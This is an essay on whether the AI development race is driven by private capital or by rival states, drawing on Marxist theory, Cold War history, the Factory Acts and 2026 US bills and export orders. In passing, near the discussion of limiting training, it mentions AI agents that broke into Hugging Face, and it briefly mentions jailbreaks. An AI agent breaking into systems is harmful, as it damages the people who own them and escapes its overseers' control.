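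## Is the race driven by capital or by rival states?

Dario Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If that is a good reason to keep going, it would still apply to a country that took its AI companies into public ownership, because the foreign rival would remain. Before blaming capitalism for the race, we need to know how much of it comes from owners who want profit and how much from governments that fear one another.

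### What Srnicek thinks now

Srnicek's *Silicon Empires* (2025), published ten years after *Inventing the Future*, divides the AI industry into four layers, each of which depends on the one below.

| Layer | What companies provide | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Products such as ChatGPT | Many firms, and the leaders change quickly |
| Models | The trained systems behind the products | A few well-known names, though 96 organisations released models in 2023 |
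| Infrastructure | Computing power in data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with 64% of the world's cloud market |
| Hardware | Chips for training and running models | Nvidia, with 92% of the market |

A company's aims depend on how it makes money. Amazon follows an "infrastructure strategy" of building data centres and renting them to as many customers as possible. OpenAI has a "frontier strategy" and hopes to attract a mass of users with the most capable general-purpose models. Only OpenAI's strategy requires it to be first, since Amazon can rent computers to the winner and the losers. But the cloud companies also fund the race. In *AI interregnum*, a review of the book, Čerkez notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023.

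Countries have strategies too. The United States concentrates on innovation, meaning better models, and China on diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through factories, hospitals and offices. Srnicek follows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country gains more from using a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it. According to Čerkez, Srnicek therefore thinks the Chinese strategy might prevail in the long run. But ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports that Ding finds China much worse at diffusion than most people suppose.

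In 2015, Srnicek and Williams complained that capitalism gave us too little automation. Srnicek's new book is about who steers AI and who profits from it, and he says in the first chapter that automation, human-level AI and existential danger are not the main subject. The argument he borrows about diffusion still resembles use fettering, because a country that invents well but spreads its inventions slowly is using them badly. But he is now comparing two countries whose AI companies are mostly private, rather than capitalism with an alternative.

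Srnicek also takes at least one danger seriously. His conversation on The Blockchain Socialist podcast, *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, covered "real biosecurity risks" that Silicon Valley's talk of safety tends to obscure.

### A sales pitch about China

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build AI with general human-level abilities. He said OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

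Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects many such pitches. When California considered a bill requiring companies to test the safety of powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for President Trump's AI plan, citing it as a reason for measures ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules. The chief executive of Scale AI, which won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, warned Congress that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States.

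This shows that companies found the idea of a race useful, but not that they invented it. The Chinese government published a plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, so American officials did not have to rely on companies for evidence of China's ambitions.

Transformer argues that they have misread China since then. The government's main AI plan never mentions AGI, and Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power into a single project, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

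These facts make a Chinese Manhattan Project unlikely, but they are weaker evidence of what China would do if it had more chips. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. According to the review in Public Seminar, Srnicek thinks China chose diffusion largely because it lacked the chips for anything else, and the United States is partly responsible for that shortage. An expert interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School also thinks American policy has slowed China's leading laboratories. We can't tell whether China really prefers diffusion until it has enough chips to choose otherwise.

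American officials also had their own reasons. They imposed sweeping controls on the export of advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and the commercial boom began. Transformer, drawing on a report in Wired, traces the controls to a small group of officials and researchers, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, calls such controls "misguided", and a trade body representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted stronger ones.

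The officials were not entirely separate from the industry, though. A government commission full of industry insiders, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that once gave OpenAI $30 million, funded two of the research organisations that influenced the policy. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

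Srnicek attributes US policy on chip exports to a conflict within the industry. Nvidia wants to sell chips everywhere, while OpenAI and similar start-ups gain when foreign competitors can't buy them. This conflict would explain why the second Trump administration banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, lifted the ban, and then allowed exports of the more advanced H200, as Public Seminar recounts.

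But this explanation is a little too convenient because it fits either outcome. Looser rules can be read as a win for Nvidia, and tighter ones as a win for OpenAI. A better test would be a case where the government acted against a leading frontier laboratory.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, anywhere in the world, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable to the public three days earlier. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which calls the move unprecedented.

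Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the order as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later.

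Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Anthropic said the government was worried about "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The government didn't publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, so outsiders could not easily judge either explanation. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies didn't review the order, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress they didn't have to.

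The government may also have held a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). A grudge alone could have led it to use the same powers. But DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which makes the security explanation more believable.

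Whatever the motive, the government took the newest products of Anthropic, a leading AI company, off the market within hours of writing to it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies simply bought Washington's policy. It also counts against the view that rivalry between states can only speed AI up, since fear of foreign powers hindered a release in this case. However, the order restricted only who could use the technology. Anthropic could still train its next model, and the order set no limit on how fast it did so.

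### Countries as giant firms

The Bolshevik economist Nikolai Bukharin wrote about an earlier race during the First World War. Bukharin, in *Imperialism and World Economy*, would not have accepted that we have to choose between capital and states. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Large firms absorb or defeat small ones, so competition within each country fades.
2. The surviving firms and banks join with the government in what he called a "state capitalist trust".
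3. These trusts compete with one another in the world market.
4. Shops compete by cutting prices, but trusts can also use tariffs, loans and, in the end, armies.

When one country builds better weapons, the others have to respond, just as they do when one raises its tariffs. By Bukharin's figures, German military spending per head roughly doubled between the early 1880s and 1908. On this view, the state competes on behalf of capital, so capital and rival states are not separate drivers of the race.

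Bukharin wrote that economic conflict between countries produces armaments, just as competition produces low prices and not the reverse. He dismissed as "cheap" the explanation that the munitions industry caused wars. He might have said much the same about Altman's sales pitch, which would have failed if American and Chinese companies hadn't already been rivals.

This theory accounts well for the letter to Anthropic and the chip controls, because a government that protects its country's capital as a whole will sometimes hurt a single company. It also fits the companies' growing ties to the armed forces. According to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs*, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of their AI at the start of 2024, and all had changed course within a year.

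The theory explains disagreements among capitalists less well. Bukharin believed that high finance had fused almost all of them into one "solid reactionary mass", and that the government carried out their common will. Srnicek finds them divided even over whether to sell chips to China. The Chinese government also disciplines its capitalists. Public Seminar describes how, from late 2020, it fined technology firms, blocked mergers and stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling $34 billion of shares to the public.

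Someone who agrees with Bukharin could answer that Beijing was protecting the rest of Chinese business from a bubble. That may be true, but if a government counts as serving capital both when it obeys companies and when it overrules them, we can't use the theory to predict much about what the government will do next.

### An arms race that nobody needed to want

E. P. Thompson, a socialist historian and leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued in *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization* (1980) that the nuclear arms race had outgrown its original causes. He used "exterminism" for whatever in a society pushes it towards mass killing, even if nobody intends that result. "We do not need the profit motive to bring us to extermination", he wrote, though he added that it helped.

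Weapons took so long to develop that laboratories in 1980 were already working on those for the year 2000, regardless of diplomacy. Scientists wanted to show what their ideas could achieve. The army, navy and air force competed for money, and Soviet factory managers liked long production runs. Each new weapon on one side gave the other side's designers a reason to ask for another. Thompson reported that one motive for Britain's £1 billion upgrade of its Polaris missiles was to give the scientists at its weapons laboratory something to do.

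Arms-control agreements sometimes diverted this pressure. The 1972 agreement between the superpowers was supposed to limit strategic weapons, but American planners accepted it knowing that they could put several warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union could do the same by 1975. Thompson puts the two arsenals together at 6,500 nuclear weapons in 1960 and 14,200 in 1979, with about 24,000 expected by 1985. The total grew by about 4% a year from 1960 to 1979 and was expected to grow by about 9% a year from then to 1985.

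To explain how this could happen without shareholders, Thompson compared the Soviet Union to a badly run university whose engineering department has too much power. The department's members want it to grow even though they don't own it. It chooses the vice-chancellor, packs every committee, takes most of the research money and attracts the best graduates.

Other Marxists disagreed with Thompson for different reasons. Davis (1982), in *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence*, thought the Cold War was a rational conflict between opposed class interests, fought mostly over the Third World, and that it would have happened even without nuclear weapons. People who pursue real interests can still miscalculate and destroy everyone. Davis also noticed that Thompson broke the causes of the race into small fragments, such as ambitious scientists and bored generals, but described their effect as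 having taken over the whole of society. That is a fair objection, because "inertia" describes a race that keeps going but doesn't explain why this one was so large.

Harman (1980), in *Marxism and the Missiles*, accepted Thompson's picture of rulers trapped by military competition but denied that it was new. He saw it as Marx's account of competing capitalists, with missiles in place of factories and defeat in place of bankruptcy. Herf (1983), arguing from outside this Marxist framework, objected that genuine political conflicts drove the arms race. He added that the Soviet Union had built up its forces in Europe while NATO was doing nothing comparable.

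Later events count against most of these theories. Thompson expected the superpowers to collide within two decades. Instead, Soviet leaders changed course in the late 1980s, the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the two sides scrapped most of their warheads. The momentum was evidently weaker than he had feared, at least once one side stopped treating the other as an enemy. Harman had blamed economic crisis for reviving the Cold War, but a much worse Soviet crisis helped to end it. The arsenals also shrank while Russia was adopting capitalism, so private ownership can't be enough to produce an arms race, though Russia could hardly have afforded one in the 1990s.

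### Racing without shareholders

The Soviet case suggests that a state can take part in an arms race without much private capital. The Soviet Union had almost none, yet it tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and kept up the competition for another four decades.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is an even better test of whether a state will race without capitalism. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme, even though it had no shareholders and no American programme left to compete with. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. A state can evidently race on suspicion alone, so China's lack of interest in AGI may not be enough to reassure Washington.

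Public ownership didn't make the work careful either. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant in the Urals after its cooling failed. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people but did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat, and the Russian president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

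We shouldn't attribute all of this to racing. The Soviet Union could be careless in civilian industry too, as at the Chernobyl power station in 1986, and secrecy may explain as much as haste. People living near the plutonium plant could not read about it in a newspaper or sue anyone. Employees of American AI companies who think their models are unsafe can at least talk to a reporter.

The danger existed under capitalism too. In a later essay, Davis describes large areas of Central Asia and the American West that Soviet, Chinese and American weapons tests have made uninhabitable, perhaps for thousands of years. The American government owned its nuclear weapons and most of the plants that made them, although private contractors ran many of the sites. The nuclear arms race was therefore mainly a race between public owners.

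### Was the Soviet Union outside capitalism?

A serious reply is that the Soviet economy took its shape from competition with capitalist states. Harman argues that Stalin's government wanted armed forces as strong as any possible enemy's and could get them only by copying the enemy's heavy industry. So it held down the living standards of workers and peasants and put the surplus into more factories. Harman says the country became one great firm, "USSR Ltd", which had to accumulate because its rivals did. Krist WM similarly describes Stalin's Five-Year Plans as an attempt by "red" elites to compete in a worldwide technological race.

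Bertram reaches a similar result without calling the Soviet Union capitalist. G. A. Cohen had explained the output bias by competition between firms, treating each country in isolation. But governments also compete, and a richer country is usually more powerful. They therefore prefer output to leisure, up to the point where overwork harms potential soldiers. They will also hold down consumption if military strength requires it. Planned economies face this pressure as much as market economies do.

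We can't infer from the Soviet record what a wholly socialist world would do, because the Soviet Union was competing with capitalist states. Similarly, if a cooperative bakery makes its members work late to compete with a cheaper bakery next door, we can't conclude that they would work late in a town where every bakery was a cooperative.

Harman's reply does not fully make his case, though. In his account, Soviet leaders accumulated because they had a dangerous rival, and this reasoning would hold even if the rival were not capitalist. By the 1960s, neither the Soviet Union nor China had significant private capital, yet they became enemies. China tested its own nuclear bomb in 1964, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border in 1969. China also had reason to fear the United States, so its bomb cannot be attributed to the Soviet rivalry alone, but the border fighting had little to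 do with profit.

Harman could say that both countries had in effect become capitalist by competing in this way. But if every state that joins an arms race counts as capitalist, then by definition only capitalism produces arms races. We would still not know what happens to a race without private owners.

Capitalism may explain the speed of the race. Rival states existed for thousands of years before capitalism, and for most of that time their weapons changed slowly. If Wood and Brenner are right that only capitalism forces producers to keep improving their methods, it supplies the engineers and factories that make a fast technological race possible. States can then take over the race. In June 2026, for example, the American government restricted models that a private company had built to sell.

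### Taking away one rival at a time

Suppose the leading American laboratory is two months ahead of the next American one and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. If a single public body took over all the American laboratories, the lead over the nearest rival would grow from two months to eight, leaving four times as long for testing before anyone caught up. In this example, competition between private companies limits safety more than competition with China does.

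The public body might not use the extra time. A company that loses to a competitor loses money, but a defence ministry may see losing to a hostile state as a catastrophe in itself. The 2013 race model predicts that rivals who feel this way will take more risks. The body might also work in secret, as the Soviet laboratories did.

Commercial rivalry and rivalry between states can each sustain a race without the other. If the United States and China became friends, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers, just as Blackburn's mill owners needed no foreign enemy to expand at one another's expense. Rivalry with other states was enough to make the Soviet Union build missiles, even though it had no customers to win.

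For now, rivalry between companies seems to affect the pace of AI development more than rivalry between states. OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety policies with other developers in mind, and their closest competitors are American. Rivalry with China matters more as an argument against slowing all developers down.

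## What does each diagnosis imply for making AI safe?

If competition between companies affects the pace of AI development more than competition between states does, one country's laws could change that pace a good deal. The two diagnoses disagree about whether those laws should speed development up or slow it down.

People who think capitalism holds AI back want public or worker ownership, which could pay for useful things that lose money. They also tend to want public data centres for hospitals and universities, open models that anyone can improve, and higher wages, which would give employers a reason to automate the worst jobs.

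People who think a company that is careful alone will fall behind its competitors want limits that apply to every company at once and outside inspectors to check compliance, or else a pause or a treaty. A more drastic remedy is to merge the companies, since a single developer would have no competitors.

These remedies conflict because some fetters also make AI safer. A high price or a closed model keeps a powerful system from a small clinic, but also from some people who would use it to attack a bank. If capitalism has slowed AI, it has also given researchers more time to learn to control AI, so anyone who wants to release the brake needs to explain how researchers would keep up. Acting on the race diagnosis also has risks. Strict limits can protect the companies that are already ahead, and a pause delays whatever good AI would have done in the meantime.

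| Question | If capitalism is a brake | If capitalism drives a race |
|---|---|---|
| Who should own the developers? | The public or the workforce | Anyone, if all face the same limits, or one owner for all of them |
| How many should there be? | Many, so that no monopoly can shelve a good idea | Few, or only one |
| Should models be open? | Yes | Safety methods should be, but not dangerous models |
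| How fast should AI advance? | Faster | More slowly |
| What should happen to wages? | They should rise, so that machines become worth buying | It makes little direct difference |

Higher wages could help fund the race, though they look harmless to both sides. Suppose a new law raises call-centre pay from $15 an hour to $20. An AI service that does the same work could then charge up to $5 an hour more before employers went back to hiring people, and the laboratory that sells it could spend the extra revenue on training its next model. A left accelerationist who also worried about the race would have to support taxing some of that revenue.

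The conflict over pace is easier to settle, because a government could limit the training of stronger models and still pay for clinics to use existing ones. Jason Furman thinks businesses use only a small part of what existing models can do, so there would still be much to gain from them. This compromise would give up some benefits that only a stronger model could bring, and it would leave the danger from current models, which include the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

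### Breaking up a laboratory

The two diagnoses conflict most directly over competition law. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, calls it a critical tool against the power of AI companies. Since the 1970s, regulators have mostly asked whether a merger would hurt consumers, for example by raising prices. Carvalho would go back to the purpose of America's Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which was to stop companies from growing powerful enough to threaten democracy. If a few AI companies supplied much of the world's mental labour, they could punish a firm or even a country by cutting it off, but having more suppliers would let customers switch.

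Regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. Two equal firms score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and four score 0.25. Splitting two large laboratories into four would therefore look like a great improvement.

It looks much worse in the 2013 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. If enmity and maximum capability are both 1 and nobody knows how capable anyone is, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − 1/n. For n equal firms, the concentration index is 1/n. Therefore

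chance of disaster = 1 − concentration index

The same split that halves the index raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and the model leaves out a possible benefit of the split: four laboratories with half as many computers each might all be slower than the original two.

A regulator can weaken a monopoly without adding another frontier laboratory. For example, it could make it easy for a bakery to move its records from one chatbot to another, or stop cloud companies from favouring their own models. These rules would increase competition among products much more than among the companies training the most capable models, though they might cut profits and make the laboratories more eager to get ahead of each other.

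Some measures could worsen the race without changing the number of competitors. For example, if a court made Google sell its stake in Anthropic, Google would no longer gain anything from an Anthropic victory. Carvalho wants regulators to trace such stakes through chains of companies. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of another controls both, but has a claim to only 26% of the second company's profits. Tracing these stakes would also help show which laboratories would gain from each other's success.

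Mergers reduce the number of companies in the race but create the concentrated power that Carvalho fears. Letting separate companies agree to slow down has a similar drawback, because rivals who meet to discuss delays can also discuss prices. The Blackburn mill owners who agreed to shorter hours saved on expensive cotton, but they also cut the supply of cloth. Congress could permit agreements about safety alone and require a government official to attend the meetings. That would make restraint legal, but any company could still refuse to sign.

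Carvalho doesn't want a slowdown in any case, calling it "unwise and nearly impossible", and recommends that America's democratic allies build their own AI systems. This would keep them from depending on a few American companies, but it could also add several competitors to the race. The new competitors would at least be friendly, and in the 2013 model the danger falls as enmity between competitors falls.

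### What the Factory Acts did

The British Factory Acts are a good precedent for a rule that binds every competitor. The Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills. It limited children under 13 to nine hours' work a day and those under 18 to twelve, and required some schooling for the youngest. An Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours. In 1864 Parliament extended the system to the potteries, a year after Wedgwood and the other firms asked for a law.

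The 1833 Act differed from earlier factory laws because it provided four inspectors with the right to enter the mills. According to Marx, Parliament had passed five laws on factory labour since 1802 without voting any money to enforce them. The inspectors' work was hard because England didn't register births until 1837, so doctors had to judge children's ages by looking at them.

Some owners also got round the limit on hours by moving women and teenagers on and off the machines in relays throughout a fifteen-hour day, so that an inspector couldn't tell how long anyone had worked. A court ruled this legal in 1850, and Parliament responded the same year by fixing when the working day could start and finish. An AI company could similarly try to split one large training run into several that each fell below a legal limit, so lawmakers should expect to revise their first rules.

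Official returns showed far fewer children under 13 in the mills by 1838, though parents and employers sometimes lied about ages. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli has argued that the law only sped up a decline in child labour that better machines and rising family incomes had already begun. If he is right, the Acts made a difference but deserve less credit than they usually get.

The evidence is better that mill owners could afford the Acts. The economist Nassau Senior warned in 1837 that a ten-hour day would wipe out their profit. But the cotton industry kept growing after the 1847 Act, and Marx wrote that this growth went together with the "physical and moral regeneration" of the workers. This suggests that a limit on every firm need not ruin an industry. A pause in AI development would be harsher, though, because the Acts still let the mills run for ten hours a day.

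### When the rival is abroad

British mill owners complained that foreign competitors would take their trade. Britain could ignore these complaints partly because its cotton industry was far ahead.

America's lead in AI is shorter. Suppose the best Chinese laboratory is eight months behind, and a new American law cuts the speed of every American laboratory by a quarter while Chinese laboratories keep their current speed. The lead shrinks by a quarter of a month each month, so it lasts 32 months. A slowdown of that length is worth having, especially if researchers use the time well, but the limit can't be permanent unless the Chinese laboratories also slow down. They might do so without a treaty if they learn a lot by studying American models.

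A treaty can also stop foreign manufacturers from gaining by ignoring a safety rule. Match makers used white phosphorus, which rotted their workers' jaws. In 1906 several European countries agreed at Berne to ban it, and Britain joined two years later. The treaty also banned the import and sale of matches made with it, so foreign manufacturers who kept using it could not sell those matches in the countries that had joined.

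That was an easier problem than AI because manufacturers already had a safer chemical that worked nearly as well, and a customs officer could have a match tested. Nobody has a safe substitute for a system that outperforms people at everything, and a government can't inspect a foreign training run at the border. It can at least look for the data centre, which needs a lot of electricity and many thousands of advanced chips, most of them from one company. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that some technology executives were themselves urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders and Casar presented their ban.

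### What the bills in Congress assume

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, rests mainly on the race diagnosis. It would apply to every "person or entity", so it would bar a public laboratory as well as OpenAI from building superintelligence. According to the official summary, it would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Sanders and Casar rightly treat a national ban as incomplete.

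Their definition of superintelligence covers any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Today's models already match professionals on many kinds of work, so a court might decide that the ban covers some of them. A ban meant to limit future systems would then force the recall of useful products, which a left accelerationist would have good reason to oppose.

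The penalties are much heavier than the small fines mill owners risked. A company could lose its right to exist, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

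*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three less sweeping proposals, which stand a better chance. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
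| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards, makes developers liable for harm to third parties and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Testing by independent organisations could start another race, this time among the testers. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, one supporter praised its "competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases. If AI companies choose and pay their verifiers, a strict one may lose clients to a lenient one. The factory inspectors didn't have this problem, because the government appointed them and mill owners couldn't hire different ones. A regulator could avoid the problem by assigning verifiers to companies at random.

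The SAFE AI draft is the only one of the three that deals directly with the race. The regulator could limit the growth of a model's capabilities, or of the resources that go into developing it, and could require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The limits would apply before a company used a model internally as well as before it sold one. Dario Amodei's proposed wait between models has a similar aim. The draft's sponsors include a Republican, Celeste Maloy, who published its outline with two Democrats in November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

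Most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect only after 18 months, the length of the whole race in Gan's model. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but the Secretary would have to recognise the emergency without most of the new inspectors and standards.

None of the three proposals would change who owns the laboratories, raise anyone's wages or give a hospital more computing power, but they wouldn't prevent these changes either. So a left accelerationist could support the SAFE AI draft and also campaign for public data centres.

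### Owning half of every company

In June, three months before the ban, Sanders also introduced a bill to give the public a half stake in each of the largest American AI companies, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune (2026) reports that it would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. They would hand over shares instead of cash. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the votes that come with those shares to block harmful decisions, according to Newsday (2026).

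In *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders told NPR that the public would be able to "say no" to some of the companies' harmful projects. This comes close to arguing that the public has to own the laboratories before it can slow or stop them. Investors lose money when a laboratory waits, and as long as they own it, they can replace careful managers and pay for lobbying against limits.

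Public shareholding might also weaken the race in a way that Sanders doesn't seem to have emphasised. A fund that owned half of both OpenAI and Anthropic would have no financial reason to prefer that one beat the other. If its influence halved their enmity towards each other, the chance of disaster in the two-team version of the 2013 model could fall from 50% to zero. It would not have this effect on laboratories abroad.

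But the public would also profit from faster AI development. Sanders expects the $7 trillion fund to receive a 5% dividend, or $350 billion a year, which is about $1,000 for every American. He told reporters that the payment "will probably go up as AI becomes more prosperous", according to Gizmodo. A commission that blocked a dangerous model might therefore have to justify smaller payments to 340 million people.

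The companies can't yet afford these payments. At Anthropic's 2026 valuation, the fund's share of a 5% dividend would be about $24 billion a year, roughly half of the company's annual revenue as of mid-2026. To pay this and still buy computers, Anthropic would have to grow very quickly, which is the pressure the bill was meant to resist. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects from the right that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from failing. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes in major companies overlook the "civic dividends".

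A bill would do more for safety if it separated the commission's voting power from the payments to citizens. The commission could hold its shares without promising anyone a yearly payment, or the government could pay citizens a fixed amount out of general taxes. The choice of commissioners would also matter, since a president who wanted to win a race with China could nominate seven people who agreed. Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did, to protect citizens from a narrow elite. The same method could fill a few of the commission's seats, though people chosen at random would need expert help to judge a model's safety.

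O'Neill and colleagues go further than Sanders. They want to turn the main laboratories into non-profit organisations under collective ownership, and they see a strong case for nationalising AI development or for a joint international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. A joint institution would reduce the race, provided countries outside it didn't build a rival. Worker cooperatives, which O'Neill and colleagues also favour, would not reduce the race by themselves.

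Their plan also includes limits on computing, mainly to save energy and materials, but these would slow AI training too. They would also prioritise specialised tools over autonomous agents. A laboratory that did this alone would lose customers to one that sold agents, so even a programme built around ownership needs a rule that applies to every laboratory.

### Years or decades

Public ownership can take decades to achieve. The British Labour Party committed itself to common ownership in 1918 and took over the coal mines in 1947, 29 years later. If unrestrained AI development carried a 5% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of catastrophe during a 29-year wait would be about 77%.

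Many people expect very powerful AI much sooner than that. O'Neill and colleagues report that in 2020 the median forecast on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system in 2062, but by April 2026 the median was 2032. That forecast moved by 30 years in six years, so it could move again. In a 2023 survey, computer scientists gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Whether the date is 2032 or 2047, a plan that depends on replacing capitalism first looks too slow.

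A government can take over a single company much faster. Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock in February 2008, five months after customers queued to withdraw their savings. But the bank needed rescuing, and its owners had little power to resist. The AI laboratories are rich enough to resist, though a crash in AI shares might give a government a similar chance.

The Factory Acts also count against the view that ownership must come first. Parliament passed the most important ones when few workers could vote, and without taking any mills from their owners. It helped that many members of Parliament were landowners who disliked the mill owners. The owners of AI companies are divided too, and some have asked for regulation. Changing who owns the companies might still help a limit last, since the mill owners kept looking for ways around the Acts. But a legal limit gives a country time to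 argue about ownership, and trying to settle ownership first may leave too little time to set one.

Krist WM trusts neither markets nor states to provide security and looks to networks of mutual aid instead. Such networks can start immediately and can feed people who lose their jobs, but they can't inspect a data centre. Srnicek and Williams criticised this kind of politics in *Inventing the Future*, where they described some well-meant local projects as "survival mechanisms, not a desirable vision for the future". They prefer to build power patiently and on a large scale, which avoids that criticism but makes the timing problem worse.

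### The emergency brake

Marx called revolutions the locomotives of history. In notes from around 1940, the German critic Walter Benjamin suggested that revolutions might instead be the passengers' attempt to pull the emergency brake. He thought German socialists had gone badly wrong by assuming that technical progress was carrying them towards their goal. His image reverses the first diagnosis by making capitalism the moving train, which its opponents want to stop.

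In *Capitalist AI*, McLean applies much the same idea to machine learning. McLean would stop its development under capitalism but keep the technology for a communist society, which could use it for medicine and for searching large amounts of information. McLean objects to the people in charge, much as someone might have opposed giving the Nazis an atomic bomb without opposing nuclear physics.

This combines the two diagnoses more easily than left accelerationism does, because it pauses development before expanding it. Its weak point is the condition for restarting. If development stays frozen until communism arrives, people may wait generations for treatments that a well-regulated laboratory could have produced. Evidence that people can control the technology would be a better condition than a change in who owns it.

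Benjamin's image of revolution as an emergency brake also has a practical problem. Any passenger can reach an emergency brake and it works within seconds, whereas a revolution is slow and hard to start. A law that pauses training is much closer to a brake, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports the Sanders and Casar bill under the words "You hit the brakes". The bill's pause would end once a new regulator was running and had established its rules. Private companies could then resume training under the same owners.
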